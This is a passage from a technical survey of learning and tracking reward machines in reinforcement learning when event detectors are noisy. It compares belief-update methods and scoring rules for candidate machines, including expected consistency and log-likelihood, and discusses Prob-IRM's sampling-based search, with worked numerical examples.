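In fully observable environments, where the agent sees the complete environment state, all three methods are consistent. The true label is a function of what the agent sees, so an ideal detector reports it with certainty, and any method that follows the machine on true labels reaches the correct machine state.

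In partially observable environments, where part of the state is hidden, only temporal dependency modelling is consistent, because it can output any function of the history, including the correct belief. Li and colleagues disprove consistency for the other two methods with small counterexamples. Both counterexamples have a hidden condition that is true or false with equal probability and stays fixed during the episode. The machine moves from u0 to u1 if the condition is true, and never leaves u1.

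If the agent never learns anything about the condition, the correct belief in u1 is 0.5. Naive tracking always puts the whole belief in one state, so no detector can make it produce 0.5. Independent updating can produce 0.5 if the detector reports 0.5 at the first step and 0 afterwards, which again means counting the evidence once. But independent updating fails in the second example, where each observation has a 50% chance of revealing the condition. The first observation reveals nothing, so the belief in u1 should be 0.5. The second observation reveals that the condition is false, so the belief should fall to 0. Since u1 has no outgoing edges, independent updating can't lower the belief, whatever the detector reports.

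Consistency is a weak guarantee because it applies only to a detector that makes no errors, and with such a detector there would be no need for a belief. Gold Mining is fully observable, so all three methods are consistent there, but naive tracking and independent updating both fail with the probabilities the robot actually has.

Li and colleagues prove that learning to act in this setting is equivalent to a standard problem whose hidden state consists of the environment's state and the machine's state. A good detector makes the best possible behavior easier to learn, but Li and colleagues also prove that the choice of detector doesn't change that behavior, because a detector's outputs depend only on the history the agent already has.

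### Agents trained on each kind of belief

Li and colleagues trained agents with all three methods in Gold Mining and in three harder environments. In Traffic Light, a car has to collect a package and bring it home through an intersection. Its camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses, and the penalty for running a red light comes only when it gets home. In Kitchen, a robot has to make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore is already done at the start with probability 1/3, but the robot can't see which ones are done until it enters the kitchen. In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car has to touch the pillar whose color an instruction names, and there are 18 possible colors.

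Outside Gold Mining, the detectors and the state predictors were neural networks. Li and colleagues trained them on 2,000 episodes per environment, collected with random actions and labeled with the true propositions and machine states. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, training continued on the agent's own episodes, so the errors there come from what the agent can't see, not from a shortage of data. The agents learned from true rewards and lacked true labels only when choosing actions.

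| Environment | Naive tracking | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Digs at the 0.6 pyrite cell and heads for the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Faces the light and waits for green | Faces the light and waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders around outside | Enters and does the chores |
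| Colour Matching | Solves the task | Solves the task | Solves the task |

Each method fails where its assumption is badly wrong. A reversing car has less than a 50% chance of running a red light, so naive tracking rounds the chance down to zero. In Kitchen, independent updating treats every step outside the door as a new 1/3 chance that a chore is done. After ten steps, the belief that a given chore is done is 1 − (2/3)^10 = 0.98, and the belief that all three are done is about 0.95. The correct values are 0.33 and 0.04. Opening the kitchen door and doing each chore carry small penalties, so a robot with this mistaken belief has no reason to go in. Naive tracking succeeds in Kitchen partly by luck, because it rounds the 1/3 down and assumes that nothing is done, which sends the robot inside.

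Averaged over eight runs, temporal dependency modelling learned about as fast as agents that knew the true machine state and reached a similar return in all four environments. Agents with a recurrent network but no reward machine made little progress in any of them. Li and colleagues also measured how much probability each method gave to the true state on 100 random episodes per environment. Temporal dependency modelling was the most accurate in every environment.

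In Colour Matching, the other two methods tracked the state poorly on those random episodes, yet their agents still solved the task. The uncertainty is greatest when the car is at the edge of touching distance from a pillar, and Li and colleagues think the trained agents drove closer. A learner working from stored traces can't avoid situations in which its belief is unreliable, as an agent can, so good returns from a tracking method don't show that it would give accurate beliefs on the traces used to infer a machine.

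Such a learner can't use temporal dependency modelling either, because the method's predictor needs true machine states as training data, and those states are defined only by the machine the learner is trying to find. Each new candidate would need its own training set, which would require true labels. With true labels for enough episodes, the learner could infer the machine directly from them, without the predictor. Li and colleagues warn that even when the machine is known, some of its transitions may be too rare in the data to train an accurate predictor.

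### Readings as evidence about the machine's state

Parac and Ardon change the update itself. Their RM-VLM method uses a table they call the transition-emission matrix. For an old state u, a new state u′ and a set of detector readings, it contains:

C[u, u′, readings] = sum of P(L | u) × P(readings | L), over all labels L that move the machine from u to u′

Here P(readings | L) is the likelihood, computed from the detectors' error rates, and P(L | u) is the prior over labels in machine state u. To update the belief, the method multiplies the old belief in each u by C[u, u′, readings], adds up the products for each u′, and normalizes the results to sum to 1. Because the readings are yes or no, the method can compute the whole table in advance. For five propositions and four states, the table has 4 × 4 × 32 = 512 entries.

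If the prior is the same in every state, this gives the same result as independent updating. By Bayes' rule, P(L) × P(readings | L) equals P(readings) × P(L | readings). The factor P(readings) is then the same for every entry, so dividing by the total cancels it. This leaves the old belief multiplied by the posterior probability of each label, summed as in independent updating.

The coffee detection confirms this. With a prior of 2/108, the entry for moving from u0 to u1 is 0.0185 × 0.99 = 0.0183, and the entry for staying in u0 is 0.9815 × 0.01 = 0.0098. Dividing 0.0183 by the sum of the two entries gives 0.65 again.

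If the prior differs between states, P(readings) differs too, so the readings are evidence about the machine's state. Suppose the Coffee task used a sensor for "the agent is holding a cup" with the same error rates. In u0, the chance of picking up a cup at any step is 2/108, and in u1 the agent is always holding one. The first detection gives a belief of 0.65 in u1, as before. If the sensor fires again, the belief rises to 0.995. If it stays silent, the belief drops to 0.02, because an agent with a cup would almost always have triggered it. Independent updating would have left the belief at 0.65 after the silent reading. This correction requires the sensor's errors to be independent from step to step.

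The language model that writes this prior divides the propositions into lasting ones, such as "the drawer is unlocked", and momentary ones, which hold only at the step when something happens. For each machine state and each lasting proposition, it marks whether the proposition is true when the machine enters that state and whether a single action can change it. These two labels set the proposition's probability to 1, 1 − ε, ε or 0, with ε = 0.005 in the simulated robot workspace. The machines there also have extra states for preconditions. For example, "drawer open" has a probability of zero while the drawer is locked, so a false detection of an open drawer cannot advance the machine.

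These rules have a large effect when the detector is poor. The precision and recall of Gemma-4-31B for "drawer open" imply that it reports an open drawer in about 33% of the frames in which the drawer is closed. If the drawer is unlocked and opening it is the next transition, one positive reading gives a belief of only 1.4% that the drawer has just opened, whereas naive tracking would advance the machine immediately.

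### Results under labeling noise

RM-VLM gets its reward machine from a language model that reads a description of the task, and no part of the method infers a machine from traces. The policy experiments in fact used machines and priors written by experts. Parac and Ardon tested the language model's machines separately, and 114 of 120 were equivalent to the expert versions. The success rates below are therefore evidence about tracking on a correct machine. Each is an average over five runs in the robot workspace, with labels that originate from Gemma-4-31B except in the last column:

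| Task | Naive tracking | Independent updating | State-dependent update | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

The state-dependent update did as well as true labels on three of the four tasks. But the agents with naive tracking and independent updating used machines without the extra states, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the prior and how much from the more detailed machines. Tracking errors don't fully explain the weak result for closing and locking, because a different algorithm for training the policy reached 92% on that task with the same kind of labels and rewards.

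In GeoGrid and a third environment, a 3D room with objects to pick up, the labels were so accurate that all the methods performed about equally well. Parac and Ardon's experiment with flipped GeoGrid labels separates them more clearly. Besides the task with six objects, it included a shorter one, in which the agent had to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order while avoiding triangles:

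| Labels flipped | Six objects: naive | Six objects: independent | Six objects: full update | Avoid triangles: naive | Avoid triangles: independent | Avoid triangles: full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 91% | 99% | 95% | 96% | 94% |
| 0.5% | 84% | 74% | 91% | 82% | 80% | 90% |
| 2% | 55% | 0% | 79% | 70% | 75% | 85% |
| 5% | 16% | 0% | 52% | 42% | 59% | 79% |

Naive tracking had the wrong machine state in 15%, 46% and 75% of the six-object episodes at the three noise levels, so its success rate fell roughly in line with these errors. Independent updating did better than naive tracking on the shorter task only when the noise was high, and it did very poorly on the longer task.

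The collapse came from the flat prior rather than from independent updating itself. In GeoGrid the propositions are momentary, and RM-VLM's rules give a momentary proposition the same probability in every machine state. The prior is therefore the same throughout the task, and the full update is mathematically identical to independent updating with a good prior over whole labels. A learner that calculates its soft labels from a good prior would do as well here with the simpler update as with the full one.

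The experiment also leaves out the problem that Gold Mining illustrates, because each flip is independent of the others. In the robot workspace, by contrast, Gemma-4-31B labeled only every tenth frame, and Parac and Ardon interpolated the labels in between, so a single mistake can affect many consecutive frames. The transition-emission matrix still treats every frame as independent evidence. With the error rates for "drawer open", each false detection multiplies the odds that the drawer is open by about 2.7. Ten in a row multiply them by more than 20,000, enough to raise a prior probability of 0.005 to near certainty.

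## Scoring a candidate machine against uncertain traces

Each candidate machine turns an episode's soft labels into a belief over its own states, and the episode's outcome shows how good that belief was. Let q be the probability that the candidate's verdict on a trace matches the known outcome. It depends only on the belief after the last step:

| Outcome of the episode | q |
|---|---|
| Success | belief in uA |
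| Irrecoverable failure | belief in uR |
| Neither | 1 − belief in uA − belief in uR |

A learner has to combine these probabilities into one score for the whole store of traces. There are two obvious ways to do it:

expected consistency = sum of q over all traces

log-likelihood = sum of log q over all traces

Expected consistency is the expected number of traces on which the machine's verdict is right. The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the verdict is right on every trace, assuming the traces are independent.

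Prefixes of one episode are not independent, so the log-likelihood shouldn't count each of them as a separate trace. If a doubtful detection leaves a belief of 0.1 in uA and the episode continues for ten more steps, the machine gives a probability of 0.9 that the episode is still running, but multiplying the values for the ten prefixes gives 0.35. Since the machine never leaves uA, one term per episode is enough. For a success, that term is the increase in belief in uA at the last step.

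### Adding up label sequences

*NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) proves that the belief in a state equals the total probability of all the label sequences that lead to it. Its example is a driving rule: if the driver is tired or the road is blocked, the car must not be going fast at the next step. At the first step, "tired" has a probability of 0.8 and "blocked" 0.3, so at least one of them holds with probability 0.86. At the second step, "fast" has a probability of 0.3. The driver therefore breaks the rule with probability 0.86 × 0.3 = 0.258, and the automaton accepts with probability 0.742. The belief update gets this result in two steps, without enumerating the 64 label sequences that three propositions allow over two steps. Eight propositions over twenty steps would allow 2^160 sequences.

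The proof assumes that the labels at different steps are independent, so repeated false detections distort q just as they distort the belief.

Manginas and colleagues use the log-likelihood for the reverse problem, in which the automaton is known and an image classifier learns the events from the outcomes of whole sequences. They compared their method with one that uses degrees of truth from fuzzy logic instead of probabilities. On synthetic 30-step test sequences, their method classified 94% to 100% correctly, depending on the pattern, and the fuzzy method classified 50% to 98% correctly. These results support scoring sequences with real probabilities, but they are not evidence for any way of finding the automaton.

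Process mining, a field that compares records of business processes with models of how the processes should run, has a similar problem when the records come from sensors. Cohen and Gal (2021), in *Uncertain Process Data with Probabilistic Knowledge*, pose the problem of deciding which of several process models a record belongs to when its events are known only as probabilities. *Conformance Checking Over Stochastically Known Logs* (2022) scores a trace by its single best match to a model. For reward machines, a score based only on the most probable label sequence can mislead. If coffee has a probability of 0.3 at each of ten independent steps, the probability of at least one coffee event is 0.97. But the most probable sequence has no coffee event, and it is more than twice as probable as any sequence with one.

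Both scores depend only on outcomes. Some learners instead look for the machine that best predicts the next label from the previous one. Parać and colleagues suspect that this works badly with noisy detectors, because the machine must also predict the erroneous labels, but they did not test this.

### Three traces

Suppose a learner is choosing between two machines. Machine A is "coffee, then office", which is correct, and machine B is just "office". In each of three episodes, the coffee detector reports some probability at one step and the office detector reports 0.9 at a later step. All other probabilities are zero.

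| Trace | Outcome | Coffee | Office | q under A | q under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Incomplete | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.955 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Success | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.9 |

For trace 1, A is right only if both events happened, so q is 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. For trace 2, A is right unless both events happened, so q is 1 − 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.955.

With a threshold of 0.5, traces 1 and 2 both become an office visit without coffee, but only one ended in success. No deterministic machine can predict both outcomes correctly. A mispredicts trace 1 and B mispredicts trace 2, so each explains two of the three traces. A learner that prefers small machines picks B because it has one state fewer.

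The soft labels preserve the difference between 0.45 and 0.05. Expected consistency is 1.99 for A and 1.90 for B. The product of the three probabilities is 0.244 for A and 0.081 for B, a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 in favor of A. A's natural log-likelihood is therefore higher by 1.10.

Both scores pick the right machine, but the margin of 0.09 in expected consistency is small. It equals 0.9 × (c1 + c3 − c2 − 1), where c1, c2 and c3 are the coffee probabilities in traces 1, 2 and 3. If the detector had reported 0.35 instead of 0.45 in trace 1, the two machines would have tied on expected consistency. The likelihood would have favored A for any c1 above 0.15.

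### Sum or logarithm

A single trace can lower a machine's expected consistency by at most 1, however poorly the machine explains it, but it can lower the logarithm without limit. Suppose the agent fetches coffee, the coffee sensor stays silent, and the agent succeeds at the office. In OfficeWorld, the probability of coffee after a silent reading is 0.0002, so q is 0.00018 under A and 0.9 under B. One missed detection therefore favors B, the wrong machine, by 5,000 to 1.

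The learner might also have clear evidence for A, such as an episode in which the coffee detector reports a probability near zero, the office detector reports 0.9 and nothing happens. Here q is almost 1 under A and 0.1 under B. With expected consistency, one such trace exactly cancels the missed detection. With the log-likelihood, it takes four, because each favors A by only 10 to 1. If the coffee detector had reported exactly zero in the missed detection, no number of these traces could offset it with the log-likelihood.

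The large penalty is correct if the probability of 0.0002 is correct. But with the prior of 1/5 for a trained agent, the probability after a silent reading is 0.0025, and the missed detection favors B by about 400 to 1. The log-likelihood is therefore most sensitive to probabilities near zero, where checking a detector's calibration takes a great many examples.

The same contrast appears in research on training classifiers with wrong class labels. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that cross-entropy, which is minus the log-likelihood, is sensitive to wrong labels, while mean absolute error, which is proportional to 1 − q, is robust to them but trains slowly. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trace both effects to the gradient. Cross-entropy weights each example by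 1/q, so the examples the model explains worst have the most influence, while absolute error weights all examples equally. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a network trained with absolute error reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while one trained with cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven passes.

Slow training is a problem for methods that adjust a machine by gradient descent, but not for a search that compares complete machines. The robustness proofs also don't carry over directly, because they concern wrong outcomes, whereas here the outcomes are certain and the errors come from the detectors.

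Zhang and Sabuncu propose a family of losses between the two, (1 − q^r)/r, with r between 0 and 1. The loss is 1 − q at r = 1 and approaches −log q as r approaches 0. In the example with three traces, A leads by 0.09 at r = 1, 0.39 at r = 0.5 and 1.10 as r approaches 0. They also try a version in which the loss stops growing once q falls below a threshold, which they set to 0.5. With that cap, B would win the example under either score, because trace 2 is the only evidence against B and the cap removes most of its weight.

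A milder safeguard is to allow a small chance that something outside the model went wrong. If the learner replaces q with 0.97q + 0.01, which assumes that 3% of outcomes are arbitrary, no trace can lower a machine's log-likelihood by more than 4.6. The ratio in the example falls only from 3.0 to 2.8.

### A bias that more data does not remove

A second weakness of expected consistency is that it can score a wrong machine above the true one, even with perfectly calibrated probabilities and unlimited data. Suppose A is the true machine, the office detector is perfect, and the coffee detector is calibrated. Of the episodes in which the coffee detector reported 0.65 and the agent then reached the office, 65% succeed. A's q is 0.65 on the successes and 0.35 on the failures, so it averages 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.545. B always predicts success, so its q averages 0.65.

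A makes up the difference in episodes without a coffee detection, where its q is close to 1 and B's is close to 0. But once more than about 90% of the episodes that reach the office include a coffee detection, B has the higher expected consistency. If the detector reports 0.96, the threshold is about 96%. A trained agent can easily produce such a mix, since it rarely goes to the office without coffee. Parac and colleagues note that traces collected by an agent already using a machine concentrate on near-optimal paths and may lack the incomplete and dead-end traces that the learner needs.

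The log-likelihood doesn't have this bias. B's verdict is certain, so the first episode that fails after a coffee detection gives B a q of zero. More generally, if the probabilities are correct, no machine has a higher log-likelihood on average than the true one, which makes the log-likelihood what statisticians call a proper score.

Expected consistency can tolerate a few badly wrong probabilities, but it requires varied traces. The log-likelihood can handle one-sided traces if the probabilities are reliable. It seems the better choice when the detector is calibrated and the score includes a small allowance for unexpected outcomes.

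### The price of an extra state

Neither score limits the size of the machine. Any four-state machine is also a five-state machine with one state unused, so allowing another state never makes the best score worse. It usually improves the score, because the extra state can fit detector errors.

If the labels are perfect, the learner can take the smallest machine that is valid on every trace. When they are uncertain, it looks for a machine that is valid on as many traces as possible, and the scoring must set how many more valid traces justify adding a state.

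Parac and colleagues use ILASP's score, which adds the length of the learned rules to the penalties for unexplained examples. The lowest score wins, so a short program can beat a more accurate one if the penalties are small. They illustrate this with a small logic problem that has two examples. A rule of length 2 explains both and scores 2, but an empty program explains one, incurs a penalty of 1 for the other and wins with a score of 1. If both examples had infinite penalties, the rule would win.

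In the example with three traces, A has one more state than B, so a penalty just above 0.09 per state is enough for B to win on expected consistency. With a penalty of 1, A would win only with at least 12 copies of the three traces, 36 in all. A's log-likelihood is 1.10 higher than B's, so under that score A would win with a penalty of 1 and just the three traces.

With the log-likelihood, subtracting 1.10 for an extra state is the same as believing, before seeing any data, that the smaller machine is three times as probable as the larger one. With expected consistency, the penalty is the number of traces the learner will leave unexplained to avoid adding a state. In both cases, a fixed penalty matters less as traces accumulate.

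A size term cannot exclude every machine that fits the traces by coincidence. Suppose it were certain that the agent passed the mail before the office in traces 1 and 3 and did not in trace 2. The machine "mail, then office" would then have q values of 0.9, 1 and 0.9. It would beat A on both scores with the same number of states. Only episodes with mail but no coffee, or coffee but no mail, can rule it out.

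### Revising labels after the outcome

Under a given machine, a known outcome also changes the probabilities of the events. Under A, the success of trace 1 raises the probability of coffee from 0.45 to 1. Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026), in *EM-NeSy*, write the revision as Bayes' rule. In the notation used here, it is:

revised probability of a label sequence = (original probability × probability of the outcome given the sequence) / q

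The machine is deterministic, so the probability of the outcome given the sequence is either 1 or 0. The revision removes every sequence for which the machine gives the wrong outcome and rescales the probabilities of the rest. One way to do this is rejection sampling, which draws label sequences from the soft labels and keeps those that fit the outcome. For trace 1, a learner that draws 1,000 sequences would keep about 405 under A, all of them containing coffee.

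Forward-backward smoothing gives the exact answer without listing or sampling sequences. The forward pass is the usual belief update. The backward pass starts from the outcome and calculates, for each step and each machine state, the probability of reaching that outcome from there. Suppose the coffee probabilities are 0.2 at step 1 and 0.6 at step 2, the office has a probability of 0.9 at step 3, and the episode succeeds. Under machine A:

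| After step | Belief in u0 | Belief in u1 | Chance of success from u0 | Chance of success from u1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.9 |

In either row, multiplying each state's belief by its chance of success and adding the results gives q = 0.612. Coffee at step 1 contributes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to q, so its revised probability is 0.18 / 0.612 = 0.29, up from 0.2. The same calculation raises coffee at step 2 from 0.6 to 0.88 and the office from 0.9 to 1. Both coffee probabilities rise because the outcome requires coffee to have happened at least once, at either step.

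Expectation-maximization (EM) uses these revised labels to improve a model. It alternates between an expectation step, which calculates the revised probabilities under the current model, and a maximization step, which refits the model's parameters to them. In the method of Seibt and colleagues, the symbolic rules are fixed and the parameters belong to a neural network that recognizes the events. The network learns from the revised probabilities as if they were ordinary labels. A "hard" variant uses only the most probable labeling.

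Seibt and colleagues prove that, with exact inference, this EM update gives the network the same gradient as maximizing the log-likelihood of the outcomes directly. In standard EM, the likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the algorithm can end at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves.

*Alignment-based conformance checking over probabilistic events* (2022), a process mining paper, learned a process model from some traces of a public event log, corrupted 100 others, and used the model to recover the true events. In the hardest setting, the true event always had a lower probability than a false alternative, so picking the more probable event would always have been wrong. Aligning the traces with the model recovered 81% of the events when the model was learned from 15 traces and 75% when it was learned from 100. The quality of the repair therefore depends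 on the model, and learning from more traces did not improve it here.

### How a wrong machine confirms itself

Revision under a wrong machine moves the labels towards that machine. Under B, the incomplete trace 2 can only mean that the agent never reached the office, so the office probability in that trace falls from 0.9 to 0. If the learner then scores both machines on the revised labels, the machine that it used for the revision gains an advantage:

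| Labels used for scoring | Likelihood of A | Likelihood of B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original soft labels | 0.244 | 0.081 | 3.0 to 1 for A |
| Revised under A | 0.995 | 0.105 | 9.5 to 1 for A |
| Revised under B | 0.315 | 1 | 3.2 to 1 for B |

A learner that started with B, revised the labels to fit it, and then looked for a better machine would keep B, because the revised labels would appear to support it perfectly. The revised labels leave out q, the denominator in Bayes' rule, which is lower when fitting the machine requires a less likely revision. For trace 2, q under B was only 0.1, because B fits that trace only if a detector that was 90% sure was wrong. To compare machines fairly, the learner should score each one on the original soft labels, since that score already accounts for how much each machine would require the labels to be revised.

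Refitting a detector offers some protection, because the same detector has to label every trace. To fit B, it would have to find the office in traces 1 and 3 but not in trace 2. If the three camera images look alike, it can't do this, and B's likelihood stays low. But a large neural network may memorize the three images. Held-out episodes would reveal this if the learner scores them before revising their labels.

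### What outcomes cannot settle

With perfect labels, two machines that give the same verdict on every event sequence the agent can produce have the same score, however many episodes the learner collects. Soft labels can make their scores differ. For example, the Coffee machine has a direct edge from u0 to uA for a step with both coffee and office. A copy in which such a step leads only to u1 is equivalent in a building where the two never share a square. But if both sensors fire on the coffee square, multiplying their posteriors assigns probability 0.31 to the impossible label {coffee, office}. If the episode then continues, q is 0.69 for the original and 1 for the copy, so ten such events favor the copy by about 40 to 1. The learner would become confident that the edge is absent without any real evidence, and the copy would fail in a building where coffee and office do coincide.

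A prior over whole labels restores the tie. Only a building with a shared square can then decide between the machines.

Another ambiguity arises when the learner also uses outcomes to refit the detectors, because it can then get the right outcomes from the wrong events. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut. In their example, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A model trained only on whether to stop can label pedestrians as red lights and still make every decision correctly. Accuracy on this task can't reveal the confusion, but the model can make wrong decisions when the rules change, for instance when a car in an emergency may pass a red light as long as no pedestrian is on the road. Marconato and colleagues consider such shortcuts hard to detect or prevent without some true labels for the events.

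Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, count the shortcuts that remain when the machine is known and the data include every possible sequence. A shortcut is a way of renaming the symbols that leaves every reward unchanged. For the task "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order", any permutation of the three names is a shortcut. With five symbols there are 3,125 possible renamings, including those that merge several symbols into one. On average, about 27 of these preserved all the rewards in their simpler class of tasks and 6 in the class that also had symbols to avoid. These counts are for graded rewards, which rise as the machine gets closer to its goal. They warn that a reward for success alone gives much less information. In the pickaxe task, it shows only that the last observation was one of the three objects, not which one or what came earlier.

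Failures can be more informative because a dead end occurs at the step where the agent breaks the decoration, which links the outcome to one event at one time. *DeepDFA* (2026) tested agents that knew the task's automaton but had to learn the symbols from rewards. On some harder tasks, these agents seemed to learn which symbols to avoid but not to recognize the sequence they had to collect. Agents with perfect symbols also failed to complete that sequence, so weak feedback was not the only difficulty.

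Fixed, calibrated detectors avoid most of this ambiguity because the coffee detector's probability refers to coffee whatever the outcome. An outcome can still show that a particular detection was false, but it can't swap the meanings of coffee and mail. A learner that refits its detectors loses this protection unless it keeps some episodes with true event labels.

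## Searching for a machine with traces sampled from the probabilities

The belief update gives q exactly for any one machine, but there are far too many possible machines to score them all this way. ILASP, the logic learner behind ISA, can search sets this large, but it accepts only hard labels. Prob-IRM therefore samples several hard traces from each soft trace and uses their frequencies to represent the uncertainty. Parać and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 and extended it in 2026.

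Parać and colleagues rejected a simpler approach, which would give ILASP only the most probable label sequence of each episode, with a weight calculated from the probabilities. They considered it too restrictive because the learner would never receive any other sequence. For example, a coffee detection with a probability of 0.45 would always become "no coffee".

### From a soft trace to weighted examples

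The 2026 version prepares its examples in four steps:

1. **Sample.** For each step and each proposition, flip a coin that comes up "true" with the probability in the soft label. Do this ten times for each soft trace, which gives ten sampled traces.
2. **Compress.** Delete the empty labels, then merge identical labels that have become neighbors.
3. **Add prefixes.** Store every shorter sequence from the start of a compressed goal or dead-end trace as an incomplete trace.
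4. **Merge and weight.** Keep one copy of each distinct trace and give it a weight that grows with the number of copies.

Parac and colleagues illustrate sampling with a successful episode of five steps. Coffee has a probability of 0.9 at steps 2 and 3, the office has 0.9 at step 5, and every other probability is 0.01. Working through the coin flips gives these chances for each compressed trace:

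| Compressed trace | Probability | Expected number in ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ | 0.858 | 8.6 |
| ⟨{coffee}⟩ | 0.095 | 1.0 |
| ⟨{office}⟩ | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| Any other | 0.038 | 0.4 |

All ten samples are labelled with the episode's outcome, so the store will probably contain ⟨{coffee}⟩ as a goal trace. But ⟨{coffee}⟩ is also a prefix of every correct sample, so the store contains it as an incomplete trace too. ISA would find no machine that fits both. Prob-IRM puts a finite penalty on each example, so ILASP can leave the rarer one unexplained and incur its penalty.

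The penalty for leaving an example unexplained is its weight:

weight = (copies from soft traces + 0.25 × copies from the previous machine) / number of examples with the same outcome

Dividing by the number of examples with the same outcome keeps a common outcome from outweighing a rare one. If the store holds 100 sampled goal traces and 900 incomplete ones, each goal trace counts nine times as much as each incomplete one. Prob-IRM then adjusts the weights to sum to a fixed penalty budget, 3,200 by default. It discards any example with a weight below 2.

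### The search

ILASP describes a candidate machine as a short logic program. For each edge, one rule states that the edge exists, and another rule for each condition states when it is blocked. Parac and colleagues describe blocked edges instead of open ones because this shrinks the search space. ILASP looks for the program with the lowest score, which is the program's length plus the total weight of the examples it leaves uncovered (those on which the machine's verdict is wrong).

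ISA adds states one at a time until a machine fits every trace. Prob-IRM can't do this because its penalties for uncovered examples are finite, so a search with too few states still succeeds by leaving some examples uncovered. Prob-IRM instead allows ten states from the start, with at most one edge from any state to another, and relies on the length term to keep the machine small.

When Parac and colleagues varied the budget, an edge had a length of 2 and each condition a length of 1. Their Coffee machine has five edges and ten conditions, so its total length is 20, well under 1% of the default budget. Because the budget is fixed, this length matters as much after many episodes as after a few, whereas a fixed penalty matters less as episodes accumulate if every trace adds to the score. The direct edge from u0 to uA, for a square with both coffee and office, has three conditions, so it adds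 5 to the length. It also requires an extra "not office" condition on the edge from u0 to u1, which adds 1. If the three outcomes share the budget equally, successes get about 1,067 of it. Including the edge then improves the score only if more than about one success in 180 depends on it. If a smaller share does, the search omits the edge however many episodes the learner collects.

### What the uncovered weight measures

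The coin flips produce each label sequence with the same probability that the belief update gives it. A machine's verdict on a sampled trace is therefore right with probability q, and on average over many samples:

share of samples uncovered = 1 − (expected consistency / number of soft traces)

In the 2024 version, every example had a penalty of 1, so ILASP minimized the number of uncovered samples plus the length of the program. Without the length term, this would be equivalent to maximizing an estimate of expected consistency.

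The estimate is rough when there are few episodes. In the earlier three-trace example, the correct machine A ("coffee, then office") had an expected consistency of 1.99 and the wrong machine B ("office") had 1.90. With ten samples per trace, A would leave 10.1 samples uncovered on average and B would leave 11.0. The standard deviation of the difference is 2.4, so B would leave fewer uncovered in roughly a quarter of draws. With 100 copies of the three traces, the expected difference is 90 and the standard deviation is 24, so sampling error would rarely change the ranking.

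The 2026 version no longer estimates plain expected consistency, mainly because it adds class weights. ILASP now minimizes the sum of three averages of 1 − q, taken over successes, failures and incomplete traces. This removes the bias towards B that expected consistency had when nearly every episode included a coffee detection. Suppose 95% of the episodes that reach the office include a detection at 0.65. Without class weights, B has the higher average q, at 0.62 against 0.57. With them, the average q for successes and the average q for incomplete traces are added together. A then scores higher, with 0.65 + 0.43 = 1.08 against 1 + 0 = 1 for B.

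Class weights don't make the score reliable in general, though. Suppose the coffee machine is out of order on 35% of visits and the coffee detector, which doesn't register this, correctly reports 0.65 each time. The mail is on the same square and has a perfect detector. If half of the episodes that reach the office pass this square, the true machine scores 0.65 + 0.83 = 1.48, and "mail, then office" scores 1 + 0.74 = 1.74. The wrong machine scores higher because its predictions are certain and usually right. Under the log-likelihood, one failure after a visit to the square would rule out the wrong machine.

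Discarding low-weight examples removes most sequences with an unusual combination of detector errors, so the search can't fit a machine to them, but it also removes rare correct sequences. For example, if successes get 1,067 of the weight budget and the store has 10,000 sampled goal traces, a trace needs 19 copies to reach a weight of 2.

Compression can erase differences between traces that the task depends on. Suppose the task is to fetch coffee twice and then go to the office. Compression deletes the empty steps between the two coffee visits and merges the visits into one. The successful trace becomes ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩, the same as a failed trace with a single visit, so no reward machine can tell them apart. The 2024 version kept one empty label between visits, which would have preserved the difference. Compression also makes the search inconsistent with tracking. If a reward machine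 needs two coffee labels in a row, a three-step stop at the coffee machine counts as one label in the stored trace but three in the belief update, so the reward machine can advance further when the agent uses it than it did during the search.

To speed up the search, Parac and colleagues require a machine to enter uA or uR exactly at the last label of a goal or dead-end trace, respectively. This also brings the score closer to what an episode's outcome shows, because a machine that accepts too early gets no credit for the success that follows. The requirement corresponds to scoring a success by the increase in the belief in uA at the last step.

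### Repeated frames

Sampling makes the same error as the belief update when readings repeat. If the sensor fires three times while the agent stays at the coffee machine, each frame is sampled independently with a 0.65 probability of coffee, so 96% of sampled traces contain coffee. If the sensor's error repeats from frame to frame, only 65% should. Drawing more samples only brings the share closer to 96%. Compression hides the problem by merging the three coffee labels into one, but nine or ten of every ten samples will still contain coffee when six or seven should.

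If the detection was false, the agent goes on to the office and the episode continues. The true machine then fails to cover 96% of the samples instead of 65%. Where the agent knows its position, as in OfficeWorld, the learner could avoid this by flipping one coin for each proposition in each square, instead of flipping one at every step as Prob-IRM does. This would be the sampling version of Li and colleagues' rule of updating the belief only on the first visit.

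Parac and colleagues acknowledge the error in the belief update and report that it had minimal practical impact in their experiments. This may be because their sensors were simulated. If the simulated errors are independent at each step, 0.96 is close to correct. A classifier given several camera images of the same view will usually repeat its mistake, so the result may not hold for a camera and classifier.

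### Learning the machine while the agent trains

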